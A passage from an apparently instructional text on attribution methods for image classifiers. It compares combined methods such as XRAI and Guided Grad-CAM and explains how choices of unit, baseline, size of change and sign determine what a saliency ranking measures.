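Other proposals combine the families more selectively. Hartley and colleagues used gradients to set the borders of LIME's superpixels, which improved its deletion score on both of their networks. XRAI does the reverse and adds regions to integrated gradients, and it overlapped with skin lesions three times as much as integrated gradients alone. Both combinations gain a better choice of units. The lesion test also favors methods that highlight regions, because a lesion is a connected area with a visible edge, and XRAI might score lower on a test that removes pixels.

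Combining methods does not always improve the ranking. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, came seventh of eight on the leaderboard of Duan and colleagues, behind Guided Backpropagation alone. A zero in either map removes the pixel from the ranking, so one method can remove pixels that the other correctly identified.

A more radical proposal is to change the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues train networks with an extra penalty for disagreement between two attribution methods:

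total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement,

where λ sets the importance of agreement. On tabular data, this raised agreement on new examples, including agreement between methods that weren't part of the penalty, but there was a trade-off with accuracy. The gain is a network whose behaviour is easier to describe with one set of scores. The method can't say which ranking was right for the original network, because it replaces that network with another one. The penalty can also push the network towards a nearly linear function, for which many methods agree by algebra.

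Agreement between methods doesn't by itself show that their rankings are correct, because the methods can share a mistake. With a black baseline, integrated gradients, gradient times input and single-pixel occlusion all miss a black ball because its pixels already match the baseline. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods use different baselines and different sizes of change, because they are then less likely to share a mistake.

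### Matching the ranking to the question

When two rankings differ, a user should first check whether they measure the same thing. Four choices determine what a ranking measures, and the user can make all four before looking at any map.

The unit being ranked should be the smallest thing the user wants to draw a conclusion about. Someone asking whether a network uses the dog or the grass needs a score for each region, found by adding up the signed pixel contributions within it. Finding a faulty camera pixel requires scores for single pixels, and LIME can't rank pixels within a superpixel.

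The baseline should be the alternative the user has in mind. A user who wants to know whether the network would still classify the image as a greyhound without the collar should replace the collar with a plausible neck, not a black patch. If no alternative is clearly right, the user should compute the ranking with several baselines and trust only the parts that hold for all of them.

Sensitivity concerns the effect of small changes to the image, and contribution concerns the effect of large ones. Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad suit questions about slight disturbances, such as sensor noise. Occlusion suits questions about losing one object while everything else stays the same. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients divide up the whole difference in the network's output between the image and a baseline. KernelSHAP does this by averaging over combinations of regions, and integrated gradients does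 it by fading in the whole image.

The sign of a contribution matters whenever we want to know which pixels are evidence against a class. Signed contributions separate the pixels that support "greyhound" from those that support "whippet" instead. Absolute values work for finding pixels with a strong effect in either direction.

| Question | Unit | Baseline | Size of change | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
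| Which pixels are most vulnerable to slight noise? | Pixel | None | Tiny | Absolute |
| Does the decision need this object? | Object | Plausible background | Whole object | Signed |
| How do the regions share the class score? | Region | A stated reference image | From reference to image | Signed |
| What speaks against this class? | Region | A stated reference image | Whole region | Signed, lowest first |

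If two rankings still differ after these choices match, the user can take the pixels that rank high in only one of the two maps, apply the change that the question is about to equally large groups from each, and compare the outputs. In the saturated example, vanilla gradient ranks pixel 3 first and integrated gradients ranks pixel 1 first. Blackening pixel 1 lowers the output by 0.4, and blackening pixel 3 lowers it by 0.2. Darkening pixel 1 by only 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, while darkening pixel 3 by the same amount lowers it by 0.02.
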